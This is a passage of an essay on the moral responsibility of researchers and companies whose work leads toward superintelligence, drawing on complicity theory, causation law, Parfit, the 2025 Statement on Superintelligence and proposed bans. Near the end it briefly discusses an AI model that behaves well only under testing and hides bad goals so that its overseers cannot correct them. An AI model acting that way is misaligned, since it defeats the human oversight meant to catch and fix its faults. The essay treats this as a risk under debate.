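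This third argument is a much better defense of Boole than of the staff of a company that has announced it is building superintelligence, because the staff know where their work is leading. Their defense has to rest on the first two arguments and on the idea that somebody else's later decision comes between their work and the harm.

In September 2026, several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed a bill in the US Congress to outlaw superintelligence, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's safety staff, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". If only the last step, building superintelligence, needs a stricter standard, these employees can consistently improve today's models while campaigning for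 the ban. Ordinary work on the models is harder to defend for someone who thinks the present path will probably end in catastrophe, as another signatory, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, does. Such a person might still stay in the hope that a ban will come in time.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) now defends the stronger view that people should hurry through the earlier steps and slow down at the end, or be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He compares the dangers of launching superintelligence with the harm done by waiting, counting only the interests of people already alive. Waiting gives safety researchers time to make the launch less dangerous, but people go on dying of disease and old age. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan was to move quickly to AI with roughly human abilities and then pause briefly before full deployment.

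The timing makes sense if a month of safety research achieves more at the end of development than at the beginning. That is plausible, because researchers could study the actual machine instead of guessing what it will be like. But the plan requires companies that have raced for years to stop just before they finish, with their rivals close behind. Bostrom himself warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, counts the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

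### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 2000, Yudkowsky defended other people's research even when he thought it might kill everyone. He believed that nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, would inevitably lead to "a planetwide and very short war", and he hoped AI would arrive first. Yet he spoke out against banning or even regulating nanotechnology because of his principle of Nonsuppression.

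One of Yudkowsky's grounds was practical: if Western democracies slowed nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it. He compared slowing it to refusing to develop nuclear weapons during the Second World War, which might have handed victory to Hitler. He favoured stopping dangerous technologies, including nuclear weapons, from spreading, but thought that suppressing their development was suicide.

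He also argued strategically from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. For every enthusiast who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, there is probably another with the opposite view. If they spend their time sabotaging each other, less far-sighted people will end up in charge of both technologies.

He based his ethical case on humility, arguing that human beings cannot trust themselves to know which research the future can do without. He could not rule out that AI hardware would need nanotechnology. He wrote that steering the future by suppressing technologies was "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires".

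Lastly, he was afraid that one ban would lead to others. Politicians who had learned to fear nanotechnology would soon look at AI and brain implants too, so people who pushed for a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill".

The ethical ground fits the last-step view well, because it concerns research whose uses nobody can foresee. The practical ground does not fit it well, because if outlaws would develop nanotechnology despite a ban, they would presumably take the last step despite one too. This did not trouble Yudkowsky, who wanted somebody to take the last step as fast as possible. He thought that any force strong enough to delay it much would drive the key research into secret projects.

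By 2012 his institute was more cautious, and Muehlhauser and Helm wanted the machine's goals settled before it began to improve itself. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction (quoted in Scher et al.). According to Bostrom, they want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better AI algorithms.

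So Yudkowsky went from protecting every step to wanting many of them banned, starting well before the last. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest breeding a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through the transition. But Yudkowsky has lost confidence that anyone could build superintelligence safely with present methods.

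In 2000 Yudkowsky argued that bans are useless because if only the careful stop, others will carry on. Scher and other colleagues of his accept similar reasoning but conclude that a ban must cover the whole world. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else did.

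His fear that bans would spread looks rather prescient, since the ban he now supports covers both the finished machine and the mathematics behind it. He expected panic to drive the spread, but the present reason is technical. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same computers, so a ban on large computers alone would gradually stop working.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

A much shorter demand has attracted far more support. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, circulated a letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training. Silicon Valley ignored it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). On 22 October 2025 the institute tried again with a text that has no time limit and concerns only the final stage of AI development.

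The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on "the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports the project. An introductory paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement does not restrict AI that falls short of this, and it welcomes AI tools for the health and prosperity they may bring.

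The word "development" can be read narrowly, to cover the final run and perhaps the preparations for it, or broadly, to cover any research that helps. Semafor read it broadly and reported a call to ban research that "could lead to" superintelligence, which would include much of what AI companies do now. The narrow reading fits the text better. It also fits the view of Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, who called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

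The first signatories disagree about much else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's announcement, lists Hinton and Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. More than 65,000 people had signed by the end of that October, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the institute later listed 134,015 signatures. Members of the public can sign, so the total is better evidence of popular support than of agreement among experts.

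The institute also released a poll of Americans in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This does not follow, because someone who wants more regulation, or who has no opinion, may still be happy for companies to race. The 64% figure is more useful, although the institute campaigns for the position it measures.

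*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a second text from March 2026, repeats the two conditions but loosens one of them. As worded in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, it asks for a consensus that superintelligence "can" be done safely, where the earlier signatories wanted a consensus that it "will" be. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists long before they trust a particular company to use it. The declaration is stricter in also ruling out any AI designed to "autonomously self-improve", which is very nearly the step Minsky warned about. That prohibition would apply even to a system still far from superintelligence.

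### Tools without a successor

If people refuse the last step, they need something else to do with AI. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* to "close the Gates" to uncontrollable general-purpose AI and to superintelligence while people go on building many other kinds of AI.

Aguirre wants to prevent a machine that is smarter than people, acts on its own, and can do almost any kind of work. A system with only some of these qualities can remain a tool. A program might predict protein shapes far better than any biologist and have no plans of its own. A household robot might act on its own all day without being clever enough to threaten anybody. Aguirre expects such systems to leave room for an enormous industry, from medicine to consumer products. He compares the limits he wants with those governments already place on nuclear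 technology and on engineering human beings. He would also let people lift these limits later, given strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion, as he explains in Keep The Future Human.

The proposal makes the last-step view more attractive because it shows how much people could keep. Its weakness is that customers want tools that do more by themselves. A company whose assistant answers questions will lose business to one whose assistant does the whole job, and each improvement of that kind looks harmless. Aguirre deals with this by stopping earlier than the signatories of the *Statement* would, at uncontrollable AI of roughly human ability rather than at superintelligence.

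The bill that the AI employees endorsed, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, also starts early. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Although a law of this kind is nominally a ban on the last step, in practice it also bans several of the steps before it. The obvious motive is that a ban that takes effect only once a superintelligence exists would come too late.

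### Cheaper steps and careless actors

A more basic problem with the last-step view is that every advance along the way makes the last step cheaper, including for the person least likely to take care. Suppose the final run would cost a billion dollars today and better methods halve the price every year. After ten years it would cost about a million. A handful of companies could afford the run today, and governments could monitor them. In ten years many thousands of organisations could afford it, and one reckless organisation would be enough to cause a disaster. The researchers who lowered the price may have behaved impeccably and had no part in the final run.

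A defender of the last-step view can reply that this is a reason to guard the last step better. Governments guard enriched uranium but let universities teach nuclear physics to anyone who enrols. Even in 2000, when Yudkowsky opposed nearly all suppression, he accepted controls on the spread of dangerous technology. AI chips could be guarded much as uranium is, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors could find and count. This would leave almost all scientists free to work as they do now. Holding back every line of research that might make the last step cheaper would do far more harm, for example by delaying medicines, and would still miss the discoveries whose use nobody foresaw.

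This reply works as long as the last step needs something scarce. But the price of that step is falling, partly because better methods need fewer chips, and if that continues, inspectors will one day have to watch ordinary offices. Nuclear weapons are different, because no physics paper will let anyone make a bomb without uranium or something equally hard to get. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. The AI Futures Project, a research group, also wants to slow AI research and delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

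Someone who relies on guarding the last step therefore has her own reason to worry about some earlier steps. Publishing a method that trains the same model with a tenth of the chips makes the last step harder to guard, while using an existing model to read scans does not. But people's obligations cannot depend only on how their work affects the price. The engineer with her video-game processor may have lowered it more than any later researcher, without knowing it.

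## How responsibility spreads to those who made the earlier steps

Unlike the engineer with the video-game processor, the mathematician Norbert Wiener knew what his work would make possible. He had written a paper for the US government during the Second World War, and afterwards a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy to help with a project on guided missiles. Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the Atlantic Monthly.

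Scholars had always given information to anyone who asked seriously, but Wiener thought that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had changed this. He believed that spreading knowledge about a weapon made its use practically certain, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians. In his view, the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted. He did not want to take part in anything similar, so he held himself responsible for choosing whom he told, even though many engineers, officers and politicians would have to act before his paper could lead to an explosion. According to Strand's *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, he cancelled a talk that same month at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was paying for it.

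Wiener admitted that his refusal was largely a gesture, since the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, an article for the Trotskyist newspaper Labor Action, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility". The refusal mattered more for Wiener's future work. He said he did not expect to publish anything else that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". But he wrongly thought guided missiles could not protect civilians at all. Armies have since used them to shoot down bombers and other missiles.

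Wiener assumed that a person who supplies an early part of a project shares responsibility for what others do with it. This assumption needs an argument, because the others make their own choices and could often have found the part somewhere else.

### Complicity and many hands

Thousands of people contribute to a leading AI model, and most could truthfully say that it would have turned out much the same without them. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. A group has done something, but each member's part looks too small to make that member responsible for it. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, uses the example of genocide, which seems to be a different wrong from the individual murders that make it up, so it is unclear how to blame any one murderer for the genocide.

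The philosopher Christopher Kutz worked out an answer using the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part, and so many bombs fell that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. Yet *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2010) describes all of the airmen as implicated in it. Under his Complicity Principle, a person is accountable for what a group does whenever she intentionally takes part in it, "independently of the actual difference I make".

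For Kutz, taking part means acting towards a shared goal. If I buy wine and you buy cheese for a picnic, neither purchase makes sense without the picnic, and each of us can say "we had a picnic". Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, describes how Kutz extends this to paid work. One example is an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Another is Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings. The US Defense Department funds her university laboratory to develop a technology that will probably go into weapons. Miriam says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of what the department is paying for.

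His principle easily covers the staff of a company that has announced it is building superintelligence. Someone who cleans the company's training data is working towards its goal, unlike the engineer who designed the video-game processor. But the staff can only be complicit if the company is doing something wrong. No AI company is trying to cause a catastrophe, so if its staff are accomplices before anything has gone wrong, the wrong must be imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. Anyone who thinks this risk is justified will say the staff have done nothing wrong.

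Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology. Kutz thinks Miriam cannot sincerely keep up her excuse, but some people are very good at deceiving themselves. Pauer-Studer asks instead whether a person's description of her job fits the rules and aims of the organisation she works for. A basketball player is still a basketball player after committing a foul, but not if he rejects the rules of the game. By this test, an employee who says she only makes AI models safer needs more than good intentions to be right. Her description of her job is wrong if her company would release the same model on the same day whatever her tests found.

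Someone can be accountable without being punished or being as much to blame as everyone else. Kutz says only that intentional participants are accountable "in some form". *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* lists what the Dresden crews might owe: regret, memory, confession, self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. Someone who stayed home in Iowa owes none of this. An AI researcher who comes to think her company's work is wrong might likewise owe the public an honest account of what she saw, even if no harm has yet occurred.

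The Complicity Principle does not reach people outside the group, such as academics who publish a method that a company later uses. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, hold developers responsible for any use they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they did not intend it. Suppose someone secretly built a machine that kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. You might cause a death, but you would not be responsible for it, because you could not have known. But if you throw a rock at someone's head, you cannot escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land.

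Trusilo and Danks write about the military use of civilian AI. One of their cases is a language model that the research group EleutherAI had released for anyone to build on. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, used it to demonstrate a battlefield assistant. There is no evidence that EleutherAI designed the model for war, but Trusilo and Danks think any developer of a general-purpose system can now foresee such uses. They add that developers may reduce their responsibility by taking precautions, such as testing for dangerous abilities and monitoring how people use the system.

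By this standard, the chip engineer resembles the person who was only breathing. A university group that publishes a much cheaper training method today is closer to the rock-thrower, because several companies have announced how they would use it.

### A later free choice

An early contributor can still argue that somebody else freely chose to take the last step. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré found this idea in everyday speech and in the courts. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, discusses one of their examples. A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. The flames are about to go out when B, who has no connection with A, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré thought people would call B's act the cause of the fire, but would trace the fire back to A if a light breeze had revived the flames instead. On their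 account, a later act that is free, deliberate and informed breaks the chain of causes, even if such an act was likely.

The person who starts the final run seems to be in B's position, but she may not meet these conditions. Vinge's researchers, who believed they were only tweaking parameters, were not informed. A company that goes ahead because its rival is about to might say it was not entirely free. Nobody who takes the last step intends a catastrophe. In the first edition of their book, Hart and Honoré required the later person to intend the result. Under that rule, the causal chain would run back to the earlier builders. In the second edition, they called this requirement "a mistake" and said the later person only has to treat the situation as an opportunity for what she does.

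More importantly, calling B "the cause" does not settle whether A should have thrown the cigarette, and it certainly does not excuse A if he knew B was standing nearby with a can of petrol. Researchers who make the last step cheaper often know that several companies are waiting to take it. Summers reads Hart and Honoré as explaining how judges reason, without justifying it. Hart and Honoré themselves wrote that once people understood these habits of thought, they might no longer want to judge responsibility by them.

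The law also sometimes holds earlier wrongdoers responsible, not just the last one. Abraham and White (2025) list at least half a dozen doctrines for cases in which one party's wrong follows another's, including one on people who negligently enable someone else's later wrong. They argue that the doctrines are inconsistent with one another, and that nobody has noticed this for more than 150 years.

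Last clear chance seems to be the legal doctrine that puts the most weight on the last actor. It began with the English case of Davies v. Mann in 1842. A donkey's owner had carelessly left it fettered on a highway, and the defendant carelessly ran into it. A person whose own negligence had contributed to his loss could normally recover nothing, but the owner won because the defendant could still have avoided the donkey. An AI researcher might similarly argue that the people who could have called off the final run, and did not, carry the whole responsibility.

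The last clear chance doctrine does not support this. Courts use it to decide between a careless victim and the person who injured him. As Mortensen explains in *Arizona's Last Clear Chance Doctrine*, they will not use it to choose between two wrongdoers who have injured a bystander, and most of humanity would be in the bystander's position.

Mortensen also denies that the doctrine is really about causes. In an Arizona case, a man was running down a busy street with his back to the traffic. A driver who should have seen him did not, and hit him. The court held that the doctrine did not apply, because both men were inattentive. If the driver had seen the runner in time and still failed to stop, he would have been liable. The runner's carelessness contributes equally to the accident in both cases, so the driver's liability depends on what he knew.

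The last clear chance doctrine has lost most of its use. The Alberta Law Reform Institute's *Last Clear Chance Rule* recommended abolishing it in Alberta, partly because dividing a loss according to each side's fault is much fairer. The doctrine was meant to soften the harsh rule that denies a careless victim all compensation, but according to Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault*, only four US states and Washington, D.C. still follow that rule.

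### Parfit's rescue missions

Courts divide fault because they have a fixed loss to share out. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake to divide moral responsibility in this way. In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", Parfit (1984) imagines that rising water has trapped a hundred miners. You and three others can save them all by standing on a platform, where your combined weight will raise a lift. The lift needs all four of you, and nobody else can help. You could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people by yourself.

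Suppose four people are needed to rescue a hundred miners, and you are one of the four but could leave to save fifty other people. If each rescuer gets credit for a quarter of the miners, joining the rescue counts as saving 25 lives, so you ought to leave and save the fifty. But then the hundred miners die. Parfit concludes that each of the four saves all hundred miners, with the help of the others. The same reasoning applies to harm. If a project needs ten people and each knows it could cause a catastrophe, none of them can divide her responsibility by ten.

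Sometimes a project would go ahead without any particular person. Suppose X and Y shoot somebody at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither changes the outcome, but both obviously act wrongly. Parfit explains that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm by itself. Two AI companies that would each build the same dangerous machine are in a similar position. Each could truthfully say that its own restraint would change nothing, but that would not be a good excuse.

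Responsibility can also extend to contributions too small to notice. Parfit describes a thousand wounded men lying thirsty in the desert, and a thousand people who each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for the men to share equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he may not be able to notice, yet together the pints relieve terrible suffering. Much AI research adds to progress in similarly small amounts. If the result is bad, a researcher cannot excuse herself merely because nobody would have noticed her paper was missing.

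Parfit also gives a case in which the last person to act does nothing wrong. X tricks you into drinking a poison that will kill you painfully within a few minutes. Y can save another person's life, but only in a way that kills you immediately and painlessly. Y knows you are about to die anyway, and does it. Parfit calls X "the real murderer", although Y killed you. You would have lived if X had acted differently, but would have died whatever Y did.

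A company might claim to be in Y's position if it took the last step just before a more reckless rival would have. But Y knows that the poison will kill you, and the company would have to be almost as sure that the rival was about to succeed, that the rival's machine would be disastrous, and that its own would be better. If it was wrong about the rival, it would be in X's position.

### Replaceability

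The philosopher Bernard Williams described the best-known case of someone who can be replaced. George, a chemist with a family to support, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. If only the results matter, George should probably accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out George's integrity. In his view, people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and George cannot treat his deepest convictions as just one more item in a calculation of results.

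Some people who join AI laboratories hope to make the work safer than their replacements would, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave related reasons for joining Anthropic. Replaceability can also count against this plan. In another of Parfit's cases, you can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and somebody else will certainly save the life if you don't, so you should save the arm. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher does little good in a job that an equally careful person would otherwise have taken.

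Every other chemist with scruples could make George's argument too. If they all act on it, they may fill a laboratory that could not have found enough staff if they had all refused. So George has to ask both what would happen if he refused alone and whether he could persuade others to refuse with him.

People can be wrong about how replaceable they are. Several founders of Anthropic worked on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Dario Amodei wanted to train it on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips was considered a lot. His team expected another company to build such a model soon if they did not. Critics reply that Google and the Chinese companies held back from spending on that scale until ChatGPT showed that it could be profitable. If the critics are right, the team was much harder to replace than they thought.

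Suppose ten people, one after another, each do something necessary for a step that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one of them refuses and nobody can replace her, the risk falls by 10 percentage points. An equal split would assign her only 1 point, which is the mistake Parfit found in the mine rescue. If there is a 90% chance that somebody else would do her part, her refusal lowers the risk by only 1 point. This matches the equal share only by coincidence, because adding ten more people would halve that share, while the effect of her refusal depends on how easily the project could replace her.

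Suppose the first person acted years before the others and saw only a 5% chance that they would complete the chain. The risk she could foresee from contributing was 5% of 10 points, or 0.5 points. The last person knows that the other nine have finished, so the risk she can foresee is the full 10 points.

| Person | Chance of completion she could foresee | Chance of a substitute | Foreseeable risk from contributing |
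|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 100% | 0% | 10 points |
| Last | 100% | 90% | 1 point |
| First | 5% | 0% | 0.5 points |
| First | 5% | 90% | 0.05 points |

Both people were equally necessary, but the last person's figure is higher because she knows more. If the first person had been certain that the others would finish, her figure would also have been 10 points. If the last person had had good reason to think many uncertain steps remained, her figure would have been lower. Timing may also affect how easily someone can be replaced. A project has years to find a substitute for someone who refuses at the start, but a refusal on the final morning could at least delay the run.

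Even the smallest figure in the table, 0.05 percentage points, comes to 4 million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. Parfit argues that nobody should ignore a tiny chance when the stakes are very high or when people will take the chance many times. But an AI researcher who follows this advice must also count the small chance that her work will prevent a catastrophe, and she may not know which chance is greater.

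### How people assign blame

Psychologists have studied whether people blame the last person in a chain more than the first. In 1997, Barbara Spellman proposed that people judge each act by how much it changes the probability of the outcome. Suppose two players win only if their coins land the same way up. The first toss leaves their chance of winning at one half, and the second decides whether they win. When they lose, people tend to blame the second player, although the result depended equally on both coins and neither player could control how their coin landed.

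Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado tested Spellman's idea in 2012 with a team challenge in which players took turns. Participants gave the last player less blame or credit if the earlier players had already settled the team's result. In a second experiment, participants did so only if the last player knew this. So how much people blame the last person to act depends partly on whether her action could still matter and what she knew about that.

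Summers describes another test of Hart and Honoré's claims, in which McClure and colleagues used versions of the forest fire example. Participants gave more causal importance to a person who revived the flames than to a wind that did so, and more to a person who lit the fire than to lightning. This supports the idea that people look for a human choice, but that choice can come at the start or the end of the causal chain.

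In a story that Summers also reports, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser had neither person act before the other. A receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take and professors may not, but both groups take them. One morning an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left for an important message. Eighteen participants rated whether each person had caused the problem, on a scale from −3 to +3. The professor's rating averaged 2.2 and the assistant's −1.2.

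Some psychologists explain this result by saying that people first decide whom to blame and then call that person the cause. If this is right, a majority that named the company behind the final run as the cause of a catastrophe would not give us an independent reason to blame it, because people might only be repeating their belief that the company had broken a rule. The coin game also gives us reason for caution, since few people who thought about it would say that tossing second makes anyone guilty. Summers notes that we need a further moral premise to get from how people judge causes to how a court ought to judge them. We also need one to get from how people judge causes to what builders owe.

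### What experts said about responsibility

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts rated how responsible seven groups were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

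Developers of general-purpose AI had a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 across nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, rated as one group, scored about the same. Members of the public who are affected by AI but don't necessarily use it had a median of 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues describe deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use, as having moderate to high responsibility. They describe users' responsibility as moderate at most in one place and as moderate to high in another.

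These experts did not think that the last person to act carries all the responsibility. One compared AI developers with social media platforms. Individuals are responsible for the misinformation they share, but this expert thought that the platforms should bear the brunt of the concern. However, the study does not show how to divide responsibility within AI development, because it puts the companies that would start a final run in the same category as many of those that took earlier steps. It groups suppliers of chips, computing power and data into another category, which received comparatively low ratings.

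The ratings are also hard to interpret as blame. Saeri and colleagues asked the experts for a single score that combined who ought to act on a risk, who is able to, and who helps cause the harm. A government might score 5 because only it can pass a law, even if it has done nothing wrong. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues think the experts' disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, such as how much weight to give near and distant causes, so more data would not resolve them. They also warn that when many groups share responsibility, it can happen that none of them takes it.

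### Whether to stigmatise AI company employees

If employees share responsibility for what an AI company does, other people have to decide how to treat them. On an online forum that many AI safety researchers use, one critic of the industry called for people to shame and ostracise its leaders, engineers, investors and lobbyists. The critic included the companies' safety staff, arguing that they make dangerous work look respectable. The critic also argued that human groups have always enforced their rules by judging people, and that the public will not believe warnings about a threat to their children from anyone who stays friends with those creating it. Employees could redeem themselves, the critic said, by leaving and telling the public what they had seen.

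Other people on the forum agreed about the danger but not the remedy. One thought it was fair to tell a researcher that her work was evil but usually wrong to call her evil, because calling her that makes it harder for her to change her mind gradually. Another worried about making an accusation that would be hard to take back. Someone who worked on alignment at OpenAI replied that he was there because he took the risks seriously. He found comparisons with the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann abhorrent and said they made him less willing to talk to his critics. One critic answered that he respected those laboratory staff who understood that their mistakes could do historic harm.

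Kutz's account supports part of the case for stigma, because under it an employee cannot excuse herself by saying that the company would have done the same without her. But it does not imply that everybody in the company deserves the same treatment. In the example of the ten builders, differences in foresight and replaceability changed one person's figure from 10 points to 0.05, and outsiders can rarely tell where a given employee falls in that range. A chief executive who has publicly put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent is much easier to judge.

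It is also unclear whether stigma would make anybody safer. If it made skilled people hard to find, each refusal would slow the work more. But the people with the most scruples would probably leave first, and companies might replace them with people like the zealous chemist who wanted George's job. Neither side has offered evidence about which effect would be larger.

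## No special standard, or a duty to build

The question of how to treat an AI company's employees arises only if their work needs a defence. Some people think it does not, because builders are scientists and engineers like any others and should be held to the same ordinary standard. Others think the people who need a defence are those who would slow the work down, since about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might be able to save most of them.

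### Bridgman and the freedom of science

The physicist Percy Bridgman thought the case for running even a slight risk of catastrophe was weak. He was also a leading critic of the idea that scientists are responsible for what their discoveries lead to. His former student J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, said in 1947 that physicists had "known sin". The next year, Time magazine quoted Bridgman as saying, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there." Jalloh (2024) presents both remarks in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* and takes Oppenheimer's to express the common view among physicists at the time.

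Bridgman believed that understanding nature takes everything a person has, and that scientists therefore cannot accept any handicap. He called limits on their tools or subject matter "unthinkable". The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), takes him to mean that knowledge is valuable enough for society to release scientists from other moral claims while they produce it. They would be free to choose their research and would not have to consider its effects outside science.

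Douglas replies that taking on a role usually adds to a person's duties. New parents gain duties to their children without losing their duties to anyone else. There are exceptions, such as the defence lawyer who need not report a client's past crimes. But that exemption works only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering those crimes, whereas nobody else has the job of thinking about the dangers of a scientist's research.

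Scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent. Suppose you set fire to a dry field to clear the brush, and the fire spreads to your neighbour's land. You were reckless if you knew this might happen and had no good reason to risk it, and negligent if you didn't think of it but should have. Douglas thinks this test is easier to apply to scientists than to most people, because they discuss the implications of their work all the time, and others can find out what a competent colleague would have foreseen.

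She also does not think that knowledge outweighs everything else. Controlled tests on human beings would be the best way to learn what many chemicals do to the body, yet no one would hand over their children for them. Outsiders cannot easily do the moral thinking for scientists, since many of the choices that matter are part of a study's methods and may not appear in the published paper. Scientists must do this thinking themselves or let other people into the laboratory to do it, and letting them in would take away the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect.

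Douglas's argument shows that all scientists owe more than honesty, care for the people they directly affect and obedience to research rules, but not that builders owe more than other scientists. This general duty may be enough to settle much of the dispute. A builder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent and carries on is reckless unless she can justify the risk, even if she has no special obligation. Official expectations have moved in the same direction. Douglas (2021), in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, describes recent statements that include a responsibility to benefit humanity as part of scientists' freedom.

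Jalloh defends a narrower version of Bridgman's view. He agrees that discovery does not justify every possible harm. But he reads Bridgman as treating science as an individual's commitment to intellectual integrity, so that moral and political values have no place in investigating a theory or deciding whether it is true. This is plausible for judging evidence, since a physicist's wish to test a bomb should not lead her to conclude that the air cannot burn. It does little to defend people who start a final training run, because starting one affects everyone, whatever those people believe about the evidence. Bridgman would also be an awkward ally for AI companies, because he disliked "Big Science" for making scientists depend on their funders' approval.

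### Agar's expected solution

Someone could accept Douglas's rule and still say that builders satisfy it, because the risk is very small and the benefits are large. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued this in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016). He was answering Bostrom, who in a 2014 book urged people to delay human-level AI until they knew how to control a superintelligence.

Agar admitted that nobody knew how to control AI, but he distinguished problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they cannot. In 2016 no battery could take an electric car 600 kilometres, yet it made sense to plan charging stations for cars that would go that far, because battery designers only had to keep doing what they were already doing. It would have made no sense to build cages for a live Tyrannosaurus on the assumption that someone would soon invent time travel. Agar considered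 the control of AI a problem of the first kind, like the batteries. He thought that the solution would come from progress in AI itself, and that delaying AI would therefore delay the solution.

Agar expected this because AI systems had knowledge long before they could act on it. IBM's Watson beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand, but it could not plan a trip there. He called such systems "clumsy agents". If machines become competent agents only gradually, the early ones will misbehave in ways that people notice and can correct, as parents correct a child. A clumsy machine might suffocate its operator, but it would fail to start a nuclear war, because that requires outwitting the people who guard the weapons. Later, a community of machines corrected in this way could restrain the occasional bad one.

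Agar was right that competence would arrive in stages, and companies have corrected many faults along the way. He is less convincing when he assumes that people will notice bad goals while the machine is still clumsy. Häggström, who warned that a model might behave well only under testing, points to growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, that current systems are beginning to understand their own situation. If a machine can hide its bad goals, people will correct only the faults it fails to hide.

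Agar compared the risk from AI to the risk of a heart attack on a morning jog, which a healthy person can sensibly accept for the sake of the exercise. The benefits he expected from AI included help with climate change, poverty and cancer. But joggers risk only their own lives. The comparison also depends on the probability being tiny, which Agar supported with his forecast of gradual progress rather than a measurement.

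### AI as normal technology

Agar thought people would probably build a friendly superintelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the concept of superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a tool and think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

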